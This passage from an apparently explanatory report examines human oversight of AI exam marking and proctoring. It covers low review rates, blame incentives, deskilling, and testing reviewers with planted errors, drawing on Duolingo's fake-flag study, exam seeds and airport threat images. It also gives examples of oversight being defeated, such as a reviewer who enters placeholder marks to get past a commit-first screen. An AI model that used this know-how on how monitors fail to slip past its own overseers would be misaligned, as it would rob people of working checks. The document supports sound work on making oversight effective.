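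ProctorU's statement also cites a University of Iowa audit, which found that faculty had reviewed 14% of flagged sessions. The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, reports that the audit covered online courses in autumn 2019. The university's online education department had offered to review the alerts, but 73% of instructors had declined, and the 14% applies only to their courses. Where instructors accepted the offer, the department reviewed more than 90% of the alerts. The software was the same in both cases, so the low figure seems to reflect who had the job of reviewing, which was an extra chore for instructors but a service the department had taken on.

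*Is Your Institution's Security an Illusion?*, a later, undated article from ProctorU's parent company, Meazure Learning, suggests that little had changed. It reports that software flags about 50% of fully automated sessions and that human proctors review only 10% of the flagged sessions, or about five in every 100 sessions overall. Outsiders cannot check these figures because the company describes the research as proprietary. The company also sells the fuller human review that it recommends, so it benefits if the figures look bad.

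ProctorU's workload estimates help explain why instructors don't do the review. In 2021, the company estimated that reviewing a 60-minute exam for 150 students would take nine hours, or 3.6 minutes per student. The later article gives an average of 47 minutes for a single university exam, or 78 hours for 100 of them. The 2021 estimate presumably covers only the flagged moments, but even that adds more than a working day to an exam the instructor still has to mark.

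Meazure Learning says in *Proctoring in Focus, Part 1* that its own specialists watch every recorded session in full. That would solve the problem of unopened recordings, but the specialists could still misjudge what they watch. Belzak and colleagues found that Duolingo's trained proctors accepted between 29% and 50% of fake flags.

### Agreement as the safer choice

A reviewer who has time and notices a possible error may still decide that correcting it is not worth the personal risk. Let *c* be the blame a reviewer expects for a wrong override and *d* the blame for wrongly agreeing with the AI. If the reviewer thinks there is a probability *p* that the AI is wrong, and cares only about avoiding blame, overriding is the safer choice only when:

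*p* > *c* / (*c* + *d*)

If wrong overrides and wrong agreements bring equal blame, a reviewer who wants to avoid blame overrides whenever the AI is more likely wrong than right. But the two mistakes are rarely discovered equally often. Suppose a supervisor who checks overrides finds 80% of the wrong ones, while complaints from candidates reveal only 10% of wrong agreements. Even if the board punishes every mistake it discovers equally, the reviewer now has to be more than 89% sure that the AI is wrong, or 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), before overriding is the safer choice for her. If she is 75% sure that an essay deserves more than the AI gave it, she protects herself by leaving the mark alone.

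Outsiders may also judge people harshly for contradicting a machine. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to act as jurors in an invented case about a missed brain bleed. Although the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, about 73% sided with the patient when an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed it. An examiner whose override turns out to be wrong could face the same reaction, because the AI had shown them the correct mark.

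Holding people accountable for their overall performance or accuracy can also make them check more carefully. In a second flight experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who were told they would have to justify either one made fewer automation errors than the others. An exam board can remove much of the advantage of agreeing with the AI by holding reviewers responsible for the accuracy of the final mark, whether or not they changed it. But the board also needs a way to find wrong marks that reviewers approved, or it will mainly hold them accountable for overrides.

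### Marking skill that nobody practises

Loss of skill develops over years, while the other causes can affect even an expert reviewer on a single day. Examiners learn a standard by marking many ordinary scripts and comparing their judgements with those of colleagues. If a machine marks nearly everything, experienced examiners get less practice and new ones may never learn the standard. Reviewers who see only unusual or doubtful answers could also lose their sense of a typical answer.

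Some of the best evidence that people can lose skills after working with AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The study did not assign doctors at random, so a change in the patients or the workload between the two periods could explain part of the fall. The doctors were experienced, which suggests that a long career may not fully protect against losing a skill.

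Marking could deteriorate more slowly or less visibly, because no laboratory test can confirm what mark an essay deserves. If all the examiners start to mark like the AI, they will agree with it more often, which may look like progress. This drift could then affect the AI itself, since exam boards use human marks to train and monitor scoring engines. Texas, for example, retrained its engine on human scores in 2024 while planning to employ far fewer scorers. Most of those scorers did not see the engine's marks, which probably slows any such drift.

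Skill matters because a reviewer adds most when they know something the machine does not. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. If an exam board lets its examiners' skill decline while the AI improves, the AI becomes more likely to be the better marker, and human review could end up making marks worse.

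### Whether an oversight rule can do harm

If reviewers often fail for these reasons, requiring them might do harm as well as waste money. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that called for such oversight. He argues that these policies depend on people doing things that the evidence suggests they mostly cannot do, such as reliably recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The requirement then gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a system that would be too inaccurate or too controversial to use alone, because a human will supposedly catch its mistakes. When the human misses them, the agency and the supplier can blame that person and leave the system in place.

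*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared an AI's marks for handwritten university exams with human marks. The two correlated at 0.97, but the AI's marks were 0.68 of a mark higher on average. The paper acknowledges that this matters most for students near a grade boundary and names human review of every grade as a main protection. However, a reviewer who reads one script at a time can hardly detect a difference that small, because careful examiners disagree by as much. Someone would have to compare the averages across many scripts, which is a separate task from reviewing each grade.

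Adding a human does not necessarily correct the faults of a poor system. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers who study safety-critical work report that bad AI predictions tend to make human experts perform worse. An exam board might therefore end up with less accurate marks than its examiners would have given without the AI.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors and less on the automation that had left them poorly prepared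 to take over.

A ProctorU spokesperson called it "unreasonable and unfair" for faculty to punish students over proctoring flags without watching the videos. The EFF, an American digital rights group, said this shifted the blame, since the company already knew that most institutions were not watching them. It also claimed that students had been punished over false flags as a result, perhaps in most cases. The 11% figure does not establish that, because many instructors may have ignored the flags altogether. But the objection about blame still has force, because a company that sells flags knowing that most institutions do not check them shares responsibility when an instructor acts on one.

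Boards still have good reason to keep their reviewers. The child-protection workers in Allegheny County corrected many of their tool's errors, and a candidate with no human to appeal to has even less protection than one with a weak reviewer. Green's argument matters most when a board considers the AI acceptable because humans review its output. A weak reviewer does limited damage if the engine is accurate enough to use without review, but if the board admits that the engine makes too many mistakes on its own, the case for using it depends entirely on how many of those mistakes reviewers correct.

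Green proposes shifting the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and approve or reject it. An exam board's leaders would have to defend the choice of engine, the caseload and the reviewers' pay, instead of pointing to the examiner who pressed "Approve". This would not guarantee a good decision, since a regulator can also approve a plan without reading it closely, but the decision would at least rest with people who have the power to reject the system.

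To show that review works, an exam board would need to compare the marks given by examiners alone, the AI alone, and the AI with reviewers. Suppose the AI gives a seriously wrong mark to 10% of essays, and reviewers correct 30% of those errors but spoil 1% of the marks that were right. The final error rate is 7% plus 0.9%, or 7.9%. Review has helped a little, but if examiners alone would have been wrong on 6% of essays, candidates would be better off without the AI. A board that reported only how many mistakes reviewers corrected would hide this.

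Such trials are rare. A researcher who worked on the Greek experiment complains in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". A trial before launch is also limited because its reviewers are fresh, probably know that someone is watching, and learned to mark before the AI arrived. Complacency sets in only after a long run of correct marks from the AI, and skill may take years to fade, so a board that passes the test in its first season would have to repeat it under its reviewers' real caseload and pay.

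## Testing reviewers with planted errors

An exam board can test its reviewers under their real caseload by planting cases with known right answers in the normal queue. It doesn't tell reviewers which cases are planted, and it counts how often they reach the right answer. A planted case might be an essay that deserves 19 out of 30 but carries an AI mark of 11, or a recording of an honest candidate with a false flag attached. Because the board created the error, it knows what the reviewer should have done, which it rarely knows about a real case.

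### Marking seeds and false threat images

Exam boards in England and Wales have long used a similar method to monitor human markers. Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some answers and agree a "definitive" mark for each. The marking software then mixes these answers, called seeds, into each examiner's allocation. The examiner doesn't know which answers are seeds and doesn't see their definitive marks. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) gives about 5% as the typical share of seeds in an allocation. An examiner whose marks fall outside the permitted tolerance may receive guidance, or have to retrain or stop marking.

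Examiners at WJEC, a Welsh exam board, mark eight seeds for each question, and anyone below the required standard must discuss the problem with a senior colleague before continuing with that question (*Marking of examination scripts*). Most boards still use seeds for on-screen marking, according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, official guidance for England from June 2026.

An ordinary seed tests whether an examiner can mark an answer unaided. A board that shows its examiners an AI mark also needs to know whether they will correct the mark when it is wrong. The board could test this by adding an AI mark that is wrong by a known amount to its existing seeds.

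Definitive marks can be wrong. Rhead and colleagues suggest this may have happened when the mark most examiners give differs from the definitive one. A board can reduce the problem by planting errors much larger than the usual disagreement between good examiners. For an essay that deserves 19, for example, it could plant a mark of 11, which few examiners would defend, rather than 17, which many might.

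Airports test baggage screeners similarly. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software inserted one. The inserted images also make threats less rare, which should counteract people's tendency to miss things they rarely see. Planted AI errors could help exam reviewers for the same reason.

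Screeners who are better at spotting inserted images also seem to be better at finding real objects. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million inserted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the inserted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. However, screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the inserted ones. For an exam board, planted cases are likewise likely to be more useful for comparing reviewers, or one season with the next, than for predicting the exact share of real errors reviewers will catch.

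### The Duolingo experiment

In 2025, Belzak and colleagues at Duolingo tested the company's exam proctors with planted flags. They randomly selected 170 sessions in which the detector had raised no copy-typing flag and proctors had found no misconduct, excluding any that had gone to a second reviewer as borderline or complex. They attached a fake copy-typing flag to each session and mixed the sessions into the proctors' normal work. The candidates already had their certified scores, so the proctors' decisions could not affect them.

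In the first study, from 30 January to 13 February, proctors rejected only 50% of the fake flags. Yet they consistently scored above 90% on the company's routine accuracy checks, according to *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, a talk by one of the researchers (Ortmann Lee, 2026).

Duolingo changed its guidelines for proctors on 28 March. It had previously told them to look for suspicious behaviour in the video, such as irregular typing, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements. In the new version, it dropped irregular typing, added the presence of an external resource, and told proctors not to uphold a flag if they saw nothing suspicious. Dropping irregular typing was probably important because the detector had already analysed the typing, so an odd rhythm was not independent evidence.

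The researchers repeated the test with 170 different sessions from 15 to 31 July, and this time proctors rejected 71% of the fake flags. For genuine flags, which the detector had raised in ordinary operation around the same times, the rejection rate rose from 9% under the old guidelines to 13% under the new ones. The increases for fake and genuine flags were both statistically significant.

Even the better result would leave many honest candidates with upheld flags. With a false-positive rate of 1%, 10,000 honest sessions produce about 100 false flags. If proctors upheld these at the same rate as the fake flags, they would uphold 50 under the old guidelines and 29 under the new ones.

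The results also differed by nationality, though the groups were very small:

| Candidates | Number in each study | Fake flags rejected, old guidelines | Fake flags rejected, new guidelines | Was the change significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western (American, Canadian, French) | 25, then 30 | 68% | 87% | No (*p* = 0.104) |
| Chinese | 28, then 17 | 18% | 71% | Yes (*p* = 0.001) |
| Indian | 15, then 19 | 40% | 58% | No (*p* = 0.303) |

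Under the old guidelines, proctors upheld 82% of the fake flags on Chinese candidates and 32% of those on Western candidates. That gap was significant, but the gap between Indian and Western candidates was not (*p* = 0.088). Under the new guidelines, the Indian–Western gap was significant (*p* = 0.029) and the Chinese–Western gap was not (*p* = 0.187). The second study included only 17 Chinese candidates, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The paper's discussion describes the improvement for Western candidates as significant, but its results do not support that.

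Belzak and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between proctors and candidates may contribute to these differences, since 70% of the proctors come from the Americas or Europe. The experiment did not test that explanation, but it shows why a board should plant enough cases in each large group of candidates, because the rejection rate can be 50% overall but only 18% for one group.

The guideline change may not account for all of the improvement. The two studies used different sessions about five months apart, and the test's content and visual design had changed in between. The detector's scores for the two sets of sessions were similar, which makes it less likely that the second set was easier. All three researchers worked for Duolingo, which has a commercial interest in showing that its security works, although the finding that proctors upheld half of the fake flags reflects poorly on that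 security.

The fake flags may also have been easier to reject than real false flags. The researchers attached them to sessions where the detector had found nothing wrong, whereas a real false flag arises because an honest candidate's typing resembles copying. A candidate who types in odd bursts may also look away or move in ways that seem to confirm the suspicion.

The result for genuine flags is the hardest to interpret, because nobody knows which of them were right. The increase in rejections from 9% to 13% could mean that proctors let more cheats through, cleared more innocent people, or both. Suppose that 18 of every 100 genuine flags were false, and that proctors rejected these as often as the fake ones and upheld every correct flag. They would then have rejected 9 of every 100 genuine flags under the old guidelines and 13 under the new ones, which matches the published figures. If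 only 10 of every 100 were false, and proctors still rejected these as often as the fake ones, the same figures would mean that they also rejected about four correct flags per 100 genuine flags before the change and six after it.

### Better judgement or more caution

To find out whether reviewers can tell correct flags from fake ones, a board needs to know how they respond to both. A proctor who rejects every flag would get a perfect score on the fake ones but be useless. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from their general tendency towards one answer.

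Let *H* be the proportion of correct flags that a proctor upholds and *F* the proportion of false flags that they uphold. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The two measures are:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A proctor who cannot tell correct flags from false ones has a *d*′ of 0, and a higher *d*′ means the proctor is better at telling them apart. The bias measure *c* is 0 for a proctor who leans neither way, negative for one inclined to uphold flags, and positive for one inclined to dismiss them.

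As a rough exercise, the acceptance rate for Duolingo's genuine flags can serve as *H*, and the rate for its fake flags as *F*. Under the old guidelines, *z*(0.91) is 1.34 and *z*(0.50) is 0, which gives a *d*′ of 1.34 and a *c* of −0.67.

| Guidelines | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.91 | 0.50 | about 1.3 | about −0.7 |
| New | 0.87 | 0.29 | about 1.7 | about −0.3 |

The proctors seem to have become both less inclined to uphold flags and better at telling genuine flags from fake ones. If they had only become more cautious, with *d*′ still at 1.34, cutting their acceptance of fake flags to 29% would have meant rejecting about 22% of the genuine ones, but they rejected 13%. One would hope for this result from an instruction that tells people which evidence to use, since a general warning to be careful might only have made them more cautious.

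These values are approximate. *H* should count only correct flags, but the genuine flags include an unknown number of false ones. If proctors rejected the false flags more often than the correct ones, both values of *d*′ are too low. The calculation also treats all the proctors as one average person and assumes that both kinds of case follow normal distributions with the same spread.

A board can get a better estimate by planting real cheating as well. Duolingo describes something like this in a promotional post. Former spies tried to cheat on its test, and the security team did not know which sessions were theirs. The company claims it stopped every attempt. The post is weak evidence of how often proctors catch cheats, but the method provides sessions where the reviewer should uphold the flag. Airport data often have the opposite gap. Buser and colleagues knew how often screeners spotted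 inserted threats but had no usable count of false alarms, so they could not calculate sensitivity or bias.

For AI scoring, the board should plant some essays that the AI has marked correctly alongside those it has marked wrongly. Without the correctly marked essays, an examiner who changes every mark would look like the best reviewer. *H* is the proportion of wrong marks that the examiner corrects, and *F* is the proportion of right marks that the examiner changes. The two rates also help the board interpret the override rates in its logs.

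### How many planted cases a test needs

Small tests give very imprecise results. If a reviewer catches a proportion *p* of *n* planted errors, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a reviewer who catches 60%, this gives:

| Planted errors | Margin of error | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | 46% to 74% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 50% to 70% |
| 200 | ±7 points | 53% to 67% |
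| 400 | ±5 points | 55% to 65% |

If a board planted 50 errors for each of two reviewers, and one caught 70% while the other caught 60%, it could not safely conclude that the first reviewer was better.

Buser and colleagues addressed the same problem using reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. When the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 inserted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching that level took 159 to 324 images, depending on the half-year.

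The highest numbers came towards the end of the four years, when most screeners were detecting nearly all the images and their scores hardly differed. Exam seeds can have the same weakness. In the 2015 physics data presented by Rhead and colleagues, examiners gave about 95% of the seeds exactly the definitive mark. Seeds that easy may help identify an examiner who isn't reading the answers, but they are little help in finding out who is best at judging difficult answers.

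A proctor who watches 80 flagged recordings a day, 5% of them planted, needs 25 working days to see 100 planted cases. A team of 25 such proctors would see 100 in a single day. Many boards will therefore learn whether their review works as a whole long before they can fairly judge individual proctors. The margin of error for a team is somewhat wider than the table shows, because one careless proctor may get several cases wrong for the same reason.

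### When reviewers recognise the test

Planted cases stop working if reviewers can tell they were planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 inserted threat images. After adjusting for how they chose the images, they found that 34% either contained a visual fault or showed an unrealistic scenario. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object in the bag, and some lay where no terrorist would have hidden them. The problem affected 65% of images when the software placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it used a bag. Screeners could learn to look for the fault instead of the weapon, which would raise their scores without improving security.

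Exam boards could easily make similar mistakes. If fake flags always pointed to moments when nothing happens, proctors would soon learn that an uneventful clip means a test. Proctors could also recognise a recording of last year's exam from the questions on the screen. Belzak and colleagues used new sessions for their second study partly because repeating the old ones might have alerted the proctors.

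The most realistic planted errors are probably ones the AI has already made. A board can collect flags that a thorough investigation found to be false, and marks that experts changed after an appeal. The dialogue essay, with the AI's mark of 11, would be a good planted case for an examiner who had never seen it. The collection will contain only mistakes that somebody noticed, so the board should add cases based on the engine's known weaknesses, such as fluent essays that are off topic.

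Reviewers can also remember planted cases. Rhead and colleagues warn that an examiner who gets feedback on a seed may recognise it if it reappears, and that the senior examiners who set a seed's mark may later encounter it themselves. The airport in Buser's study replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but familiarity may still have contributed to the rising scores. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more images, especially the easy ones, once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

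If a board removed the cases its reviewers fail, marking would look better but the check on it would be weaker, as Rhead and colleagues point out about dropping difficult seeds. Using too many difficult seeds would make ordinary marking look worse than it is. A separate team could choose the mix before the season and publish its rules for retiring a case, so that managers who are judged on the catch rate cannot change the mix.

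### Protecting candidates and keeping reviewers' trust

No candidate should be worse off because a reviewer was tested. In seeding, the candidate receives the definitive mark and the examiner's test mark does not count. Duolingo used sessions whose results were already certified. For planted AI errors, it is safest to use a copy unconnected to the candidate's live record, so that the board cannot release a wrong mark if a reviewer approves it. The fake flag should never appear in the candidate's file, where a university or another investigator might later mistake it for a real one. The board also needs a lawful basis for reusing answers and recordings, because they are personal data.

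Planted cases take time away from real ones. If they make up 5% of a reviewer's cases, they take about one hour in every 20. If a reviewer does badly on the planted cases, someone should recheck that person's recent decisions on real candidates, because the same lapses probably affected those decisions.

Duolingo's proctors did not know that some flags were fake, which made their behaviour more natural. But a board that tests its staff secretly for years may lose their trust when they find out. The airport screeners knew that images were inserted to monitor their performance, but not which bags would contain one. An exam board can likewise explain the practice in the contract and in training, and agree with staff how it may use the results. Reviewers who know about the tests may work more carefully, which is a benefit as long as the tests continue.

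Telling reviewers about planted errors could lead them to suspect a trick in every suspicious case. A proctor who expects fake flags might dismiss real ones too readily, so the planted cases should include correct flags, and the test should count both correct flags dismissed and false flags upheld. Immediate feedback is also risky. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who see threats mostly as inserted images may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no inserted threat. A proctor could likewise become less careful after learning that a flag was not a test.

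Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. An exam board that did this after 20 planted cases would punish reviewers largely for bad luck and encourage them to warn one another about the cases. A fairer approach would be to use early results for coaching and wait for a much larger sample before removing anyone from review.

### Proving compliance with a checklist or a test

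Planted cases could also help a board show that it meets the duty of effective oversight in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that overseers have received adequate training and been told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. Alternatively, the provider or deployer could run an empirical test, in which overseers work with the system for a set time and researchers record whether they notice and correct wrong outputs.

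A checklist is quick, cheap and easy to repeat, but an organisation can pass it without having effective oversight. For example, before its first study, Duolingo had trained proctors, written guidelines and a rule that the human makes the final decision. An auditor could have ticked each of those items while proctors were upholding half of the fake flags.

Langer and colleagues emphasise that empirical tests need time and people with research skills, and that results from one setting may not apply to another. Nobody has settled how often an organisation should repeat the tests, or whether every software update or change of staff requires a new one. Some duties lack a clear right answer to test against. Fairness, for instance, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

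Some of these costs are lower for exam boards than for most organisations. Boards that use seeds already have answers with agreed marks, software that mixes them into the marking queue, and staff who analyse the results. A small university that buys AI proctoring has none of these, and might reasonably expect the supplier to run the tests and share the results.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical testing, perhaps by testing where a checklist gives no clear answer. A checklist can establish whether the override button works or whether a reviewer has completed the training, but not whether a reviewer who approves 600 essays a day reads them. If 5% of those essays contained planted errors, the reviewer would see 120 such essays in four days, and catching almost none of the errors would strongly suggest that the reviewer wasn't reading the essays.

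The test should also check whether the reviewer's correction of each planted error reaches the candidate's final result. If the board counted only the marks entered, a reviewer whose corrections never reached that result would look excellent. Someone would have to check the final score in a test copy of the results system to find the problem.

The law sets no required catch rate, so a board has to choose its own. It should do this before the test and explain the choice in terms of how many wrong results would otherwise reach candidates. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and an organisation can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best available. A board would be doing this if it declared a catch rate of 55% sufficient only after seeing a result of 60%.

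## Training reviewers and designing what they see

If planted cases show that reviewers miss too many errors, an exam board can retrain them or change what they see while they work. Duolingo's proctors, for example, rejected more fake flags after the company rewrote their guidelines. Exam boards have long trained people to mark, but they have much less experience training people to oversee a machine that marks, and there is little evidence on how to do it.

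### How a human scorer qualifies

In Texas, training starts with answers that pupils wrote when the state tried out a question. Educators apply the rubric to some of these answers, agree on a score for each and discuss why it deserves that score. Answers that clearly illustrate a score become "anchor" responses, with notes based on the discussion. A note might explain why an essay with a clear main idea but little support gets one point for ideas instead of two.

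New scorers study the anchors for the questions they will score, then work through practice sets. Both come with notes, and supervisors are available to help. The Texas Education Agency lets scorers score pupils' answers only if they then pass a qualification set.

The engine must also pass a qualifying test. The agency tries it on answers it has not processed before and requires it to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another. Both tests measure the ability to mark, but not whether a person would notice the engine's mistakes. That matters less in Texas because most scorers there never see the engine's marks. A board that shows its reviewers an AI mark also has to teach them to notice when the mark is wrong, and test whether they can.

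### What overseeing a machine adds

Reviewers need to know how their system tends to fail. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* reports that AI marks were too sensitive to surface features such as essay length and range of vocabulary. A reviewer who knows this can check more carefully when a short, plain essay gets a low mark or a long, ornate one gets a high mark.

The pattern can change with the AI's instructions. In the essay test from *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave an average score of 66.3, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 6.1.

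| What the AI had | Average mark | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The essay alone | 52.4 | 11.0 |
| The essay and a mark scheme | 53.6 | 9.8 |
| The essay, a mark scheme and five example scripts | 64.0 | 4.3 |

Without example scripts, the AI was about 14 marks too harsh on average. Adding them made its average nearly right but bunched its marks in the middle. Training that warned reviewers about harshness would be out of date as soon as someone added the scripts. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), which tried 27 versions of a marking prompt, likewise found that agreement with human markers depends on the model, the prompt and the institution. A board therefore needs to brief reviewers again, using errors from its own exams, whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

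Reviewers also need practice on wrong marks that the AI gives with high confidence. The board could adapt its usual practice sets by adding an AI mark to each answer. Some of the wrong marks would come with a high confidence value and a fluent justification. After deciding, the reviewer would see the experts' mark and a note on any error the AI made. To qualify, reviewers would have to correct most of the wrong marks and leave most of the right ones unchanged.

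Training should include practice in what reviewers do after they find a wrong score. In a practice copy of the system, Ruth could change the dialogue essay's score from 11 to 19, give her reason and confirm that the candidate's result changes. She could then find two more undermarked dialogues and have to report the pattern to someone with the authority to hold back results.

These proposals are based on an analogy with ordinary scorer training, so a board should use planted cases to check that the proposals help reviewers catch more errors. Teaching reviewers about known failures may also lead them to focus on those examples and overlook new kinds of mistakes.

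### When overseers go back to marking

Experienced graders do not automatically know how to oversee AI grading. Faas and colleagues gave people under 15 seconds to check each AI-graded answer. They ran their workshops with four groups of three experienced graders, gave the graders a sample solution, and told them that university rules required a human to look for errors.

Most participants started grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. Some felt bored or useless. One said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

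Participants then thought of better ways to choose what to check, such as looking for unusual answers, answers with zero or full points, and students just below the pass mark. One participant who looked for undeserved full marks felt bad about taking points away, while another in the same group found it more satisfying to try to save students from failing because of an AI error. If reviewers choose their own cases, they may tend to raise marks and leave inflated ones alone. The board can prevent this by choosing the cases itself, including some at random.

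Faas and colleagues identified four needs. Participants wanted to understand their role and responsibilities, understand what the AI could do and how it reached its decisions, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with other people and with the AI. The researchers combined these needs with a theory of what makes work satisfying to produce twelve design considerations. Several raise practical questions for exams:

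- To discourage people from regrading everything, two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers. This suits someone who monitors a whole exam, but not a process in which a person must decide each mark, because the board would have no record of agreement.
- Some participants preferred to ask the AI to grade an answer again instead of correcting it themselves. This keeps the roles separate, but a reviewer who could do nothing else would have no real override.
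- The interface could display the AI's average certainty for each exercise, the distribution of points, and the effect of any change to the grading scheme. A chief examiner could use these to find a faulty question.
- Participants wanted to discuss odd answers with colleagues, and one group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing them. An exam board would need a confidential and kinder version, but discussion could help reviewers discover that several odd marks have the same cause.
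- Some wanted an AI with a human-like or animal character, including a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues warn that this could increase bias, which seems a good reason to leave it out of exam software.

These designs are paper mock-ups of what twelve people preferred. The workshops did not test whether any of the designs would help reviewers catch more errors.

### Whose mark comes first

An exam board can arrange human and AI marking in three ways. Suppose Ruth, a reviewer, would give an answer 19 on her own, and the AI gives it 11. If she sees the AI's mark first, she may give 15 instead. If she marks first, she records 19, then sees the 11 and can reconsider. In parallel marking, she records 19 without ever seeing the 11, and the board's rules determine what happens when the two marks differ.

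If Ruth marks first and then sees the AI's mark, she can correct a slip of her own, such as a missed page. She might also lose confidence and change a mark that was right, so the board should keep both her first and final marks. Parallel marking removes the pressure to change. The University of Cambridge suggests sending work to another human assessor when the human and AI marks differ widely. However, if the AI bunches its marks in the middle, many of these extra readings will go to excellent and very weak essays, and its agreement with an examiner on an average essay will be little evidence that the mark is right.

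A British pilot shows how hard it is to ensure that educators properly review AI marking and feedback. Jisc, a technology body for UK colleges and universities, has been testing these tools with 38 institutions, according to FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach*. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) describes "unintentional steering", in which AI feedback influences the educators who are supposed to review it critically. It also describes the risk that they will glance at the work and the feedback and click "next". Jisc sees some logic in this, since staff adopted the tools to save time.

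The most promising approach in the pilot was what Jisc calls dual marking. An educator reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI's draft feedback, then comments on both the work and the draft so that the AI can revise it. The educator focuses on the work's overall quality and standout features, while the AI checks it against the marking criteria and writes the detailed feedback.

An exam board would have to adapt this. Noting an essay's strengths does not commit an examiner to a mark, so examiners should record their own mark before they see the AI's. Jisc's version could also be a problem in England because it has the AI judge attainment against the criteria, which Ofqual expects a human assessor to do.

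Graide, one of the pilot's tools, looks for similarities between new work and work the educator has already commented on, then suggests comments based on the earlier ones. It does not use a large language model. The educator checks that each suggestion matches their earlier judgements. People may find it easier to recognise a misuse of their own comments than to assess someone else's, but the tool could also repeat the educator's mistakes.

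Jisc's conclusions come from participants' feedback, and the pilot did not compare different orders of review in a controlled way. It is also unclear whether dual marking saves time. In Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026), Jisc's Tom Moule suggests that the benefit may instead be richer feedback for the same effort. Richer feedback is more useful in coursework than in an exam where students receive only a grade. Jisc's *Formative First* (2026) notes that many institutions remain cautious about giving AI a significant role in final marks.

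### Making people commit before they see advice

Psychologists have tested the idea behind dual marking in other tasks. A "cognitive forcing function" interrupts quick, automatic thinking, as a checklist does in medicine or aviation. With AI, it might require people to give their own answer before they see the machine's. Later papers usually cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that such designs can reduce over-reliance, but *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

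Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises an experiment (*n* = 373) on judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The designs worked particularly badly for participants who did not much enjoy effortful thinking. None of these experiments involved marking, so a board cannot assume that asking its examiners for a mark first will work.

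If the software hides the AI's mark until Helen enters her own, she can also get around this when she is in a hurry by typing 15 for every essay and then switching to the AI's figure. The board would have 600 marks a day recorded as independent, though she had read none of the essays. It would notice only if it checked whether her first marks were related to the quality of the work.

### What explanations and confidence values do

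A reviewer's screen may show the AI's mark along with its reasons, its confidence or the passages it used. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several such combinations on people checking whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and its verdict was right only about 60% of the time. Each participant saw one type of display.

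| What the checker saw | Checker's accuracy when the AI was right | Checker's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
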